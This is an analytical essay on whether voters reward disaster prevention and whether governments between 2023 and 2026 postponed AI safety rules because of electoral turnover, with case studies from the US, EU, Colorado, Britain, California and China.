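Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that election returns show only whether people voted for a party, not whether they like its policies. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They weighted the answers to resemble the population, but neither sample was random. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a majority also supported more spending on prevention when it required a sacrifice such as higher taxes.

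People may give a pollster the answer that makes them look sensible, so Gilens and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. Thirty percent mentioned prevention, nearly as many as the 33 percent who mentioned relief. They also presented nine arguments for prevention and ten for relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who read both sets. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55.

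In the test most relevant to incumbents, respondents considered a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others the governor had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention increased the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points with more spending on prevention and by 1.5 points with more spending on relief.

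Support for prevention crossed party lines, and strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government preferred it to relief. Respondents rated the risk of corruption as only a moderate reason to prefer relief, which is some evidence against Gailmard and Patty's suggestion that voters see prevention budgets as waste. But Short still treats waste as a possible concern in his advice to officials. He told Georgia Tech that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, the project is bipartisan and officials explain why it is needed.

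Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino, who set out to explain opposition to long-term investment, stress that this is significantly below half. Gilens and colleagues read the same number as evidence of mass support for preparedness. Actual budgets favour Gilens and colleagues' reading. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3 percent of the total, far less than the median respondent gave it.

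Other answers in the same survey are less encouraging. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would cost $2 million and save $20 million in a flood that comes once every ten years. On average, it would pay for itself in a year, yet more than 30 percent of respondents opposed it or were indifferent. Some may have underrated what prevention can do. When Bechtel and Mannino told a random group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, the group moved only a little over $5 million of its $100 million from relief to preparedness.

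### How voters can want prevention and still not reward it

Voters may favour prevention without learning who provided it. In the years Healy and Malhotra studied, federal preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments, was usually between $1 and $2 per person over three years. Farmers know when they receive a cheque for ruined crops, but hardly anyone notices a small grant for a flood-control project. Gilens and colleagues' respondents knew what the governor had done because the survey included that information.

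The survey and the election returns are compatible only if almost no voters knew about the spending, or if the survey greatly exaggerates how voters would react to it. Suppose the governor's gain of 9.9 points applied to presidents too, but only among voters who knew about the spending. The election returns are consistent with a total gain of at most about 0.1 points, so only about 1 percent of voters could have known. In a real election, where voters also consider parties and other issues, informed voters might shift by only 2 points, in which case up to 6 percent could have known. Either figure is believable for an obscure federal grant.

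Politicians add to the problem. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) ran a survey experiment on American state legislators and compared the results with public opinion. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

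These legislators misjudge what voters want, but they may be right about what wins elections. If voters never hear about preparedness, relief wins more votes, whatever people tell pollsters. The mistake can also sustain itself. An official who thinks nobody cares about a flood-control project will not advertise it, so voters will not hear about it or reward it at the next election, and the official will seem to have been right. To break this cycle, a politician has to believe that voters want prevention and that she can make them notice it.

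### Telling real support from cheap answers

People can endorse prevention in a survey without giving anything up. To see whether they act on what they say, Gilens and colleagues looked for every state ballot measure between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preventing or preparing for natural disasters. Of the 11 that legislatures put to voters at general elections, 82 percent passed, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. They found a statewide opinion poll for only one measure, California's 2006 measure to borrow money for flood control. About 60 percent of respondents with an opinion said they would vote for it, and 64 percent of voters did.

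The referendums fit the idea that ignorance keeps voters from rewarding prevention, because a voter who can approve a levee directly does not have to work out which politician to thank for it. But they are a fairly easy test of patience. Several, including California's, funded the work with bonds, so voters could have the protection soon and leave much of the bill for later, whereas an AI pause would require sacrifices now for benefits later. There were also only eleven referendums, and Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that supporters sometimes timed them to follow a disaster.

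An experiment during a real campaign would be more convincing. Researchers could choose half of a state's precincts at random and tell voters there what the incumbent had spent on prevention and which taxes had paid for it. If voters fail to reward prevention because they don't know about it, the incumbent should gain votes in those precincts. If survey respondents say they support prevention but don't vote on it, the incumbent's vote share should not change. A less expensive test would repeat Healy and Malhotra's comparison with data on local news. If ignorance is the obstacle, preparedness spending should win votes only where newspapers covered it.

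### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Very few American voters treat AI as their main concern. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the poll figures just before the midterm elections for *Was this the AI election?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, people named, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres, while 22 percent named the economy. In battleground states the figure for AI was still below 1 percent, but that put it above crime, gun policy and racism. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.

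These polls measure how voters rank AI against other issues, not whether they want it slowed. Someone who names the economy as their top issue may also favour a pause. Simply asking whether AI development should slow down would have the same weakness as the disaster surveys, because respondents could say yes without giving anything up. A better question would state what a pause might cost a household each year and that the benefit might come under another president, then offer a choice between a candidate who would impose the pause and one who would not.

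The size of the sacrifice matters here. Furman's estimate that the AI boom has raised US output by 0.6 percent amounts to more than $500 a year for each American. The disaster surveys mention higher taxes without giving an amount, and the federal programmes that voters ignored cost a dollar or two per person. Broad support for prevention on that scale is weak evidence of how people would react to losing hundreds of dollars.

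Campaign professionals evidently thought AI as an issue could sway voters. According to Hashim and colleagues, technology and AI ranked sixth among Democratic advertising topics by spending, just ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee published suggested messages that mentioned AI or data centres. The main attack was that Republicans had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers. An advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but tax breaks and electricity bills were more typical subjects.

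The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged the next day that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, describe a similar view as an uncontroversial early verdict. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

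Individual races do not settle the disagreement. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarizing a column by the journalist Casey Newton, cites Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated a senator he had called "the face of data centers". But voters in the same elections were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, and Democrats won in many unlikely places. Hashim notes that the industry-backed group Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. That loss is weak evidence about the power of the industry's money, because it was a single race in a landslide.

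A fairer test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with similar Democrats who did not, and there were plenty of both. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found anti-technology or anti-data-centre advertisements by Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. If those candidates made no larger gains than the others, the issue probably won them few votes.

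A small group of committed voters can still matter in a close race. Suppose AI is the main issue for 3 percent of voters, and a promise to restrict it raises a candidate's share of their votes from half to two-thirds. The candidate's overall margin improves by 1 point. If they are only 0.5 percent of voters, the margin improves by less than 0.2 points. Either gain would be smaller if most of these voters already supported the candidate's party.

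The clearest evidence comes from places where AI infrastructure was on the ballot. By Merchant's count, voters chose to halt, restrict or ban data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity.

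### Are these voters impatient?

Impatience explains little of what voters do about disasters. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, people who described themselves as very patient gave preparedness only about 2 percentage points more of the budget than the least patient did, and favoured the dam by about 0.7 points more on a ten-point scale. Both differences are consistent with impatience reducing support for prevention, but neither is large enough to explain why a government spends thirty times as much on relief. Voters' ignorance about who provides prevention is a better explanation.

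Votes against data centres are weak evidence of whether voters will accept losses now for later benefits, because the benefits of keeping a data centre out begin immediately. Residents worried about their electricity bills can support a ban without caring about what happens in the 2030s. The loss of investment may mostly hurt companies and people elsewhere, and as Newton points out, the laboratories can build in another state or country.

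For these voters, the early cost comes from AI itself. A government that followed their wishes could restrict data centres at once, as the pandering models predict for popular precautions. It might be much less interested in safety research, which does not lower electricity bills.

A national pause would be harder to defend to voters if it slowed the economy. Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party did better in counties where incomes had grown faster. The incumbent would therefore lose support over the economy, the issue most voters put first, while any credit for safety would depend on an issue few of them mention. That balance could change if AI began to cause serious harm, as it did for levees after Katrina, although the example of New Orleans suggests the change might not last.

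Voters would know about an AI pause, unlike a levee, but they still could not see a catastrophe it had prevented. This is the only explanation for why voters don't reward prevention that Healy and Malhotra did not test. Surveys about hypothetical governors cannot test it either, because they describe what the governor spent, not a disaster that was prevented.

Texas may soon provide some evidence on how voters respond to the costs. If Hinojosa imposes the moratorium she promised, Texans will have several years to see how it affects jobs, tax revenue and electricity bills before they next elect a governor in 2030.

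## What governments did about AI safety rules between 2023 and 2026

No government has imposed an AI pause, so there is no direct record of a government leaving one for its successor to impose. But since 2023 governments have adopted, delayed and repealed many milder rules, such as requirements to report safety tests or to check AI systems that make decisions about people. If turnover leads governments to postpone costly AI policies, there should be some sign of it in how they handled these rules.

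### Four signs of turnover-based postponement

The turnover models suggest four things to look for:

- Governments date obligations after the next election.
- When the date approaches, whoever is in office moves it again.
- Governments likely to lose office delay more than secure ones.
- Governments that delay still want somebody to act later.

A late start date is weak evidence of electoral motives on its own, because almost every law gives companies time to prepare. Suppose elections come every four years and a legislature passes a law at a random point between them. If companies get one year to prepare, the obligations begin after the next election a quarter of the time, and if they get two years, half the time. Repeated delay is better evidence, but persistent lobbying could also cause it.

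The link between a government's electoral weakness and delay is the most informative sign that short political horizons are the cause, because rivalry with other countries should restrain secure and insecure governments about equally. Support for later action helps to rule out sincere disagreement with a rule, since a government that thinks the rule is harmful would not want its successor to adopt it.

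Mild rules are limited evidence of whether governments would accept a pause. In Furusawa and Lai's model, governments adopt a policy at once if its cost is low enough. A reporting duty may well meet that condition, so its quick adoption would not show that a government would accept a pause. Companies also bear most of the cost of such rules, whereas a pause could slow the whole economy. Some of the rules deal with discrimination rather than catastrophe, and their benefits begin as soon as companies comply.

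### The American order that a successor revoked

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, a year before an election that his party lost. The order gave companies training the most powerful models 90 days to begin reporting their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any existing model had used, so it placed little burden on companies at first.

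Biden's electoral prospects were poor, yet he set this obligation for January 2024, well before the election. The Commerce Department did not propose a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports until September 2024, and the administration left office without completing it. That could be postponement, though federal agencies often need more than a year to write a rule.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024. Three days later, he signed a new order that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and made American dominance in AI the goal. Rivalry with China and the wishes of technology investors may both have influenced him, but the platform shows that his party opposed Biden's order before he returned to power.

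Trump did not want these reporting duties at any date, so revoking them was different from deferring them. The models of procrastination do not explain his decision, but the risk of such a reversal can affect what an incumbent does beforehand. A party that expects its rival to repeal a rule may still adopt one that requires little sacrifice, as Biden did, but has much less reason to adopt one that requires a lot. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and a future president considering a pause could reasonably fear that it would be revoked too.

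### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, describes how an amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the Act's dates.

| Obligation | Original date | Date after the amendment |
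|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| New bans, including on AI-made intimate images of people without their consent | none | December 2026 |

The research service dates the amendment to 29 May 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the Parliament's vote in June. Either way, legislators postponed the largest set of high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply.

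The official reason was that preparations were late. In May 2023 the European Commission had asked two standards bodies to write technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published one standard in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Some countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

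The missing standards are a reason for delay unrelated to elections, since governments do not write them. But governments are responsible for creating national authorities, so a government that wanted to avoid the duties could neglect this work and then cite the lack of an authority as a reason for more time.

Companies also wanted the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year halt to the Act's main obligations. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time, although from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that Brussels changed little of substance and only gave itself more time.

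The electoral calendar gives little support to the turnover explanation. In early 2024 the Parliament approved a law whose duties would begin after the European elections in June. But the new dates fall before the next European elections, in 2029, and within Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's second term, so the Parliament and Commission that postponed the duties will still be in office when they begin.

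National governments also had to approve the amendment, and they may have had their own elections in mind. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, between the old and new dates for most high-risk duties. However, the EU has 27 member countries, most of which hold elections every four or five years, so any 16-month delay would include about eight national elections, whatever the motive.

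The amendment also left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which apply to the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that legislators also added new bans that would begin within months. If they had been postponing whatever was costly and useful for safety, the duties for the most capable models would have been obvious ones to delay.

### Colorado's moving date

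Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the first broad American AI laws in May 2024. It aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by placing obligations on developers and others, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Those obligations were to begin on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 the state postponed them to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, the state repealed the law and enacted a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

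Polis, a Democrat, could not run again in November 2026, and his term ends less than two weeks after the new law takes effect. His successor will therefore handle nearly all of the enforcement.

Business groups want still more time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others complained to the state's attorney general about the tight schedule and other issues at a hearing in October 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the attorney general's office kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that this promise would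 not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection is especially strong because the attorney general, Phil Weiser, also leaves office in January.

Colorado postponed its AI law twice, then replaced it before it was ever implemented with a law that *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes as narrower. When Governor Polis signed the original, he said he worried about its effect on the technology industry and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. The delays resemble the model's plan, which is reversed whenever it comes due, but a government that was only procrastinating would still want the whole law later.

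Democrats held Colorado's governorship and both chambers of its legislature throughout, so the delays did not follow a decline in the party's power. Outside pressure did grow, however. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that opposed burdensome state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. Lobbying, the threat of a federal challenge and Governor Polis's own reservations explain the delays and the narrower law, while electoral turnover explains at most the timing.

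### Britain's promised bill

Successive British governments have accepted that the most powerful AI models may need binding rules, but none has introduced a bill devoted to them.

| Date | Prime minister and position | Policy on a law for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative), far behind in the polls | Accepted a long-term need for binding rules, with no commitment to legislate |
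| July 2024 | Keir Starmer (Labour), with a large new majority | Promised to "seek to establish" legislation |
| May 2026 | Keir Starmer, under threat from his own party | Left an AI bill out of the legislative programme |
| December 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour), recently in office | Rejected a national law and sought an international agreement |

Sunak's government argued that binding measures introduced too early could fail to reduce the risks, soon become outdated or stifle innovation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI regulation in the UK*. A&O Shearman's *UK AI policy developments and where next* notes that the government still recognized a long-term need for requirements on the developers of highly capable models. A government heading for defeat thus supported action by a later government. But a secure government could also have given its reason for waiting, which was that regulators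 should learn more first.

Labour took a firmer line in opposition. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). About five weeks later, the new Labour government said in the King's Speech only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the government removed an AI bill from the speech at the last minute and did not say why.

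This change is the best evidence in the British record that taking office itself alters a party's view. Trump had not yet returned to the White House, and five weeks was too short for much new information about AI to emerge. A party that minds a policy's drawbacks only when it governs would behave this way. But new ministers also have many bills competing for parliamentary time, and they discover drafting problems that an opposition party can ignore.

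Labour's strength makes turnover a less convincing explanation. The law firm Pinsent Masons put the new government's working majority at 180, and the next election was not due until 2029. A government that secure should have had little present bias, yet it deferred the bill as Sunak's failing government had.

By January 2026 the government would not give Parliament a timetable for an AI bill, saying that it does not speculate on future legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) had reported that some Labour sources expected a bill in the May 2026 King's Speech, but none of the speech's 37 bills and draft bills was on AI. The speech came the morning after Starmer had fought off immediate threats to his leadership, according to the New Law Journal. His weakness might explain why he avoided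 a difficult bill in 2026, but not why he had also avoided one in 2024.

Labour leaders probably still believed that AI was dangerous. Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026, that AI could advance faster than humans' ability to control it. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to reach an agreement that year, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

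A week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law. He argued that the country might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the government's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. The possible loss is large, since AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to an estimate based on OECD forecasts in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

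Reynolds's argument and the turnover theory lead to different predictions. A minister who was delaying because of turnover would be happy for a later British government to pass the law. If Reynolds is right, a law passed by Britain alone would be a mistake at any date, while a joint agreement would be welcome now. Burnham's G20 plan fits Reynolds's argument, and it is due to produce results about two years before Britain has to hold an election. He may be waiting for other countries to share the burden rather than leaving it to his successor.

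The government's own backbenchers disagree with it. Labour members hold seven of the eleven seats on the committee, which found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called for an AI bill and a new regulator without delay. Labour backbenchers and ministers face the same party election prospects, so turnover between parties cannot by itself explain why the backbenchers want to act sooner. Ministers, unlike backbenchers, have to deal with Washington and the companies, and would be blamed if access ended.

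Britain's AI minister defended the government's inaction in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) by promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Days earlier, he had refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on copied material without a licence can be sued, but the law does not ban the training.

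In October 2026 the British government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Like the monitoring system in the earlier example, this power would make later action easier, but whoever is in office when the need arises would still have to decide whether to use it and would face most of the political backlash.

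### California's veto and its later law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and eventually hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He also said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work on another law.

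California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety bill, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It took effect on January 1, 2026, at the start of Newsom's last full year in office.

Newsom could not run for governor again in either year, so turnover in the governorship cannot explain why he refused in 2024 and agreed in 2025. He might have had a presidential campaign in mind, but that was possible in both years.

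In June 2025, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published their recommendations, and SB 53 followed them in stressing transparency. SB 53 was also less demanding than the 2024 bill, as it did not require developers to be able to shut models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the 2024 bill, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. New information and lobbying could each explain this sequence. Newsom himself kept his promise to act later, although it had at first looked like the rhetoric of a procrastinating government.

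### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

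These dates are evidence against postponement due to electoral turnover, because they fall within four months of the signing and two years before Trump's term ends. However, his party had just lost control of Congress when the task force set them. The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections, so even a short deadline was likely to fall after the vote.

But the accord requires very little compared with a pause. Audits and safety teams cost almost nothing next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that the companies are investing, and no company has to slow down. Under the turnover model, even an insecure government will adopt a policy that requires so little. Since Trump had dismissed the dangers of AI as a hoax, he may have signed because voters wanted reassurance or because the companies preferred voluntary commitments to a law. It is still unknown whether he would postpone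 a scheduled pause as its date approached.

### The bill that would stop development now

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would halt advanced AI development immediately. The bill appears to contradict the claim that politicians postpone costly policies.

However, its sponsors were in opposition, where the turnover model predicts different behaviour. The party in the earlier example counts survival in full but counts the cost of a pause only when it is in office. If that cost is 6 and the party has an even chance of winning the next election, it values the options as follows.

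| The party is | A pause now | A pause next term |
|---|---|---|
| in opposition | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| in office | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The party prefers an immediate pause only in opposition, when its rival would bear the whole burden. The model therefore predicts an opposition bill that demands immediate action, but sincere and patient politicians would propose one too.

The Democrats' midterm victory brings a better test closer. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. He may have become more cautious as his party gained power, or he may have wanted a ban that could pass. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in December. Even with a Democratic Congress, the sponsors would need Trump to sign the bill or enough votes to override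 his veto. A future Democratic president who believed in the danger would directly face the choice described in the model.

### China, where one party expects to stay

The Chinese Communist Party expects to govern indefinitely. If the prediction about dominant parties is right, it should be more willing than an insecure government to accept losses now for benefits later.

China has regulated some parts of AI quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023, and a final version took effect that August. In March 2025 the government issued rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, which took effect that September. In the same years, the European Union was still preparing to apply most of the AI law its Commission had proposed in 2021.

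China's speed in regulating AI does not show that its government is willing to wait for benefits. The 2023 rules require chatbots to avoid content that threatens the Communist Party's authority, which benefits the party immediately. The final version was also milder than the draft and exempted research on systems that companies do not offer to the public, which is research a pause would have to stop.

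China has also delayed broader AI legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the plan for 2025. An amendment to the cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI safety but also provides for support of AI research. China had no general AI law by the end of 2025, and it has not paused frontier development.

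Rivalry between the United States and China explains better than fear of losing elections why neither country has tried a pause. China has no competitive national elections, so it should have been the more willing of the two if electoral fear were the main obstacle. The comparison is rough, because Chinese leaders may think the danger is small or worry about their own positions within the party. China is also behind in the AI race, so it would give up its chance of catching up by pausing.

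### Which cases fit, and how the choice of cases can mislead

The table sets each case against the four signs.

| Case | Obligations dated after the next election | Date moved as it approached | More delay when the government was weak | Delaying government wanted later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | No | No, the successor revoked it | No | Does not apply |
| EU high-risk duties | In 2024, but not in 2026 | Yes, once | Unclear | Yes |
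| Colorado's AI Act | Yes, in the 2024 and 2026 laws | Yes, twice | No | Yes, but in a narrower form |
| UK frontier AI bill | No date set | Expected dates slipped repeatedly | No | Yes |
| California's veto and law | No | No | No | Yes, and the same governor acted |
| White House Accord | After the midterms, before the next presidential election | Too early to tell | Unclear | Does not apply |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | Not yet law | Does not apply | No, its sponsors want action now |
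| China's general AI law | No competitive national elections | Yes, dropped from the 2025 plan | No | Probably |

Britain fits the models best. Its governments kept supporting rules without introducing them, and Labour's promise became vaguer as soon as the party took office. Colorado shows the clearest pattern of postponed dates. But governments in both places delayed when they were strong, and delay did not clearly increase in any case as a government's chance of losing office rose. Such an increase is the one sign that lobbying, foreign rivalry and missing standards would not normally produce, so its absence is a serious problem for the turnover explanation.

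The problem does not rule out an effect of turnover, because there are only eight cases and most governments' prospects of staying in power hardly changed while they were making these decisions. Turnover might also strengthen other pressures without having a visible effect of its own. For example, a minister who fears losing access to American models has more reason to wait if someone else may soon be in charge.

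The cases are also less independent than they look. After January 2025, the US government opposed strict AI rules at home and abroad, which could have encouraged delay in Brussels, London and Denver at the same time. If the four postponements share that cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

A different selection of cases could lead to a different conclusion. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law in December 2025 whose duties begin on January 1, 2027, two months after her re-election bid. Including that law would strengthen the impression that politicians delay obligations until after elections. South Korea's AI law, however, took effect in January 2026 as planned, although the government delayed fines for at least a year. Reporters and lawyers focus more on delays and repeals than on rules that start on time, so a search for AI policy will tend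 to overrepresent postponements. It will also miss policies that governments considered privately but never announced, which would count as postponements too.

A fairer test would list every AI law passed since 2023 and record when each takes effect before looking at the politics. If ten laws in places with four-year terms each gave companies a year to prepare, about two or three should take effect after the next election by chance. Chance alone would produce six or more only about 2 percent of the time. If six or more did take effect after an election, researchers could check whether the governments that passed them were behind in the polls.
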